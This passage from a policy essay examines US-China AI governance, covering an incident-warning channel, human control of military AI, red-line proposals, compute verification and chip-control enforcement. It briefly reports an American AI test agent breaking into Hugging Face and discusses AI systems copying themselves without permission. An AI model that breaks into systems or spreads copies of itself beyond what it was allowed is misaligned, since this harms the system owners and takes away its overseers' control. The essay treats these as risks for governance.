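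The channel's main purpose is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been broken into. If an American test agent broke into a Chinese power company, five days of uncertainty could be dangerous. A workable agreement would name an office that is staffed at all hours, set a deadline for a first warning, and state that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility.

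Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government appears to have published results from the November round.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, which is much broader. Xi called for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry's account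 describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The closest precedent is from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to conventional war. But until both governments publish the same wording, neither can easily accuse the other of violating it.

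### Proposals for binding limits

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without permission. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

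Other campaigners want to slow or stop development itself. PauseAI wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general systems, and ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the American states' threshold, and would require countries to register even small groups of AI chips.

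Whether states could check one another's compliance depends on the type of limit.

| Limit | What to count | Who could inspect | How a breach might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above a set amount of compute | Chips, electricity use and training records | Foreign or international inspectors in data centres | Missing chips, unexplained power use, or a model too capable for its declared training |
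| No release without agreed tests | Test results for each model | National institutes that repeat one another's tests | A released model fails a repeated test |
| No self-copying systems | Copies running without permission | Developers and cloud companies | Copies appear on other people's computers |
| No major military action without a human | Human approvals | Probably nobody outside the armed forces | Possibly only after an attack |

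#### Counting compute

Compute is the easiest of these to count. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations therefore needs

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in just over three months with 30,000 chips, which would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A site like that is hard to hide.

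A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need only 300 of those chips for the same time, and they would fit in an ordinary server room. This is why the draft treaty would register groups of chips with as little computing power as 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach the limit. A low limit covers a larger number of dangerous models, but it requires inspectors to check far more places, including ordinary server rooms.

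Inspectors would also have to distinguish a banned training run from permitted work, since the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. They could require data centres to keep records, then repeat small samples of the work to see whether the results match the records. But inspectors who can examine a training run might learn how to copy it. Each side would probably want its own staff present and the other side's computers kept offline, and both would have to trust the equipment used for checking.

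The international ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is easier to enforce because violations can be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that one banned gas was entering the atmosphere faster than declared production could explain. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret AI training run would leave no such trace, so evidence would have to come from chip sales, electricity records, spies or whistleblowers. An agreement should therefore protect employees who report violations, including to foreign inspectors.

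#### Counting human decisions

Red lines on use are easier to state but harder to verify. An inspector could read a rule requiring a person to approve every strike and still not know whether that person had ten minutes to decide or two seconds. Major powers are unlikely to let a rival inspect their command systems to find out. A public promise may still be useful, because officers and officials can cite it to oppose a plan to remove people from the decision, but it should not be presented as a verified limit.

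### Sovereignty, competition and enforcement

Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes reports. One democratic argument for such opposition is that voters can remove a legislature that writes a bad AI law but have little influence over an international agency. However, refusing inspection lets a country keep control over its own laboratories without making it safer from laboratories elsewhere. An agreement could let each state write its own rules, provided that those rules achieve specified results.

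Bessent argues that America's technical lead is the best defence against attackers' use of dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. A lead helps defenders find flaws first, but it helps less against an accident in an American laboratory, and the agent that broke into Hugging Face was American. A country that fears falling behind could, for example, pass a limit on training that takes effect only once another named country adopts an equivalent one. This would avoid the worst outcome for a country that acts alone.

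Enforcement is the hardest of the three issues because no court can compel a great power to shut down a data centre. States could instead restrict trade with countries that stay out of an agreement, as the ozone agreement does. AI chips are the obvious goods to withhold because very few manufacturers make the most advanced ones. The United States already restricts their sale to China, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But using chip controls to win a race makes it harder to use them to enforce a shared limit, since China would gain little by complying if the restrictions stayed either way. The controls also become less effective as China develops its own chips, although Bessent thinks it is many years behind.

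These difficulties are a reason to start with measures that work even if one side cheats. An incident warning is useful to the country that receives it, and better testing methods help whoever uses them. Limits on training would need much more trust, or far better inspection than any country now accepts.

### The view from poorer countries

Ashby argues in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that countries with the means to develop AI have dominated international discussions of its risks. People elsewhere may worry more about surveillance by authoritarian governments, automated decisions that shut them out of banking, or the collection of personal data in war zones. Ashby wants the UN and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, to have a greater role.

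This objection is about who sets the agenda, and it is compatible with taking catastrophic risk seriously. Ashby compares AI to nuclear weapons, where a few governments' decisions can affect the whole world. A country with no frontier AI developer would also suffer in an engineered pandemic, probably with fewer hospital beds and vaccines. It therefore has a strong interest in how others build AI, but almost no influence over them.

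Safety measures can also widen the gap in access. On 12 June 2026, the US government blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Such a ban may keep criminals from using the models to hack, but it also prevents a Kenyan bank from using them to find flaws in its own software. The New Delhi declaration's wording on access is therefore relevant to catastrophic risk, even though the declaration never mentions that risk.

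The ozone agreement dealt with a similar inequality by giving developing countries more time to comply and a fund that has paid them billions of dollars to change their factories. An AI agreement could offer early security fixes, access to defensive models and a share of the testing work to countries that accept its limits. That would give them a reason to join beyond the hope that richer countries will be careful.
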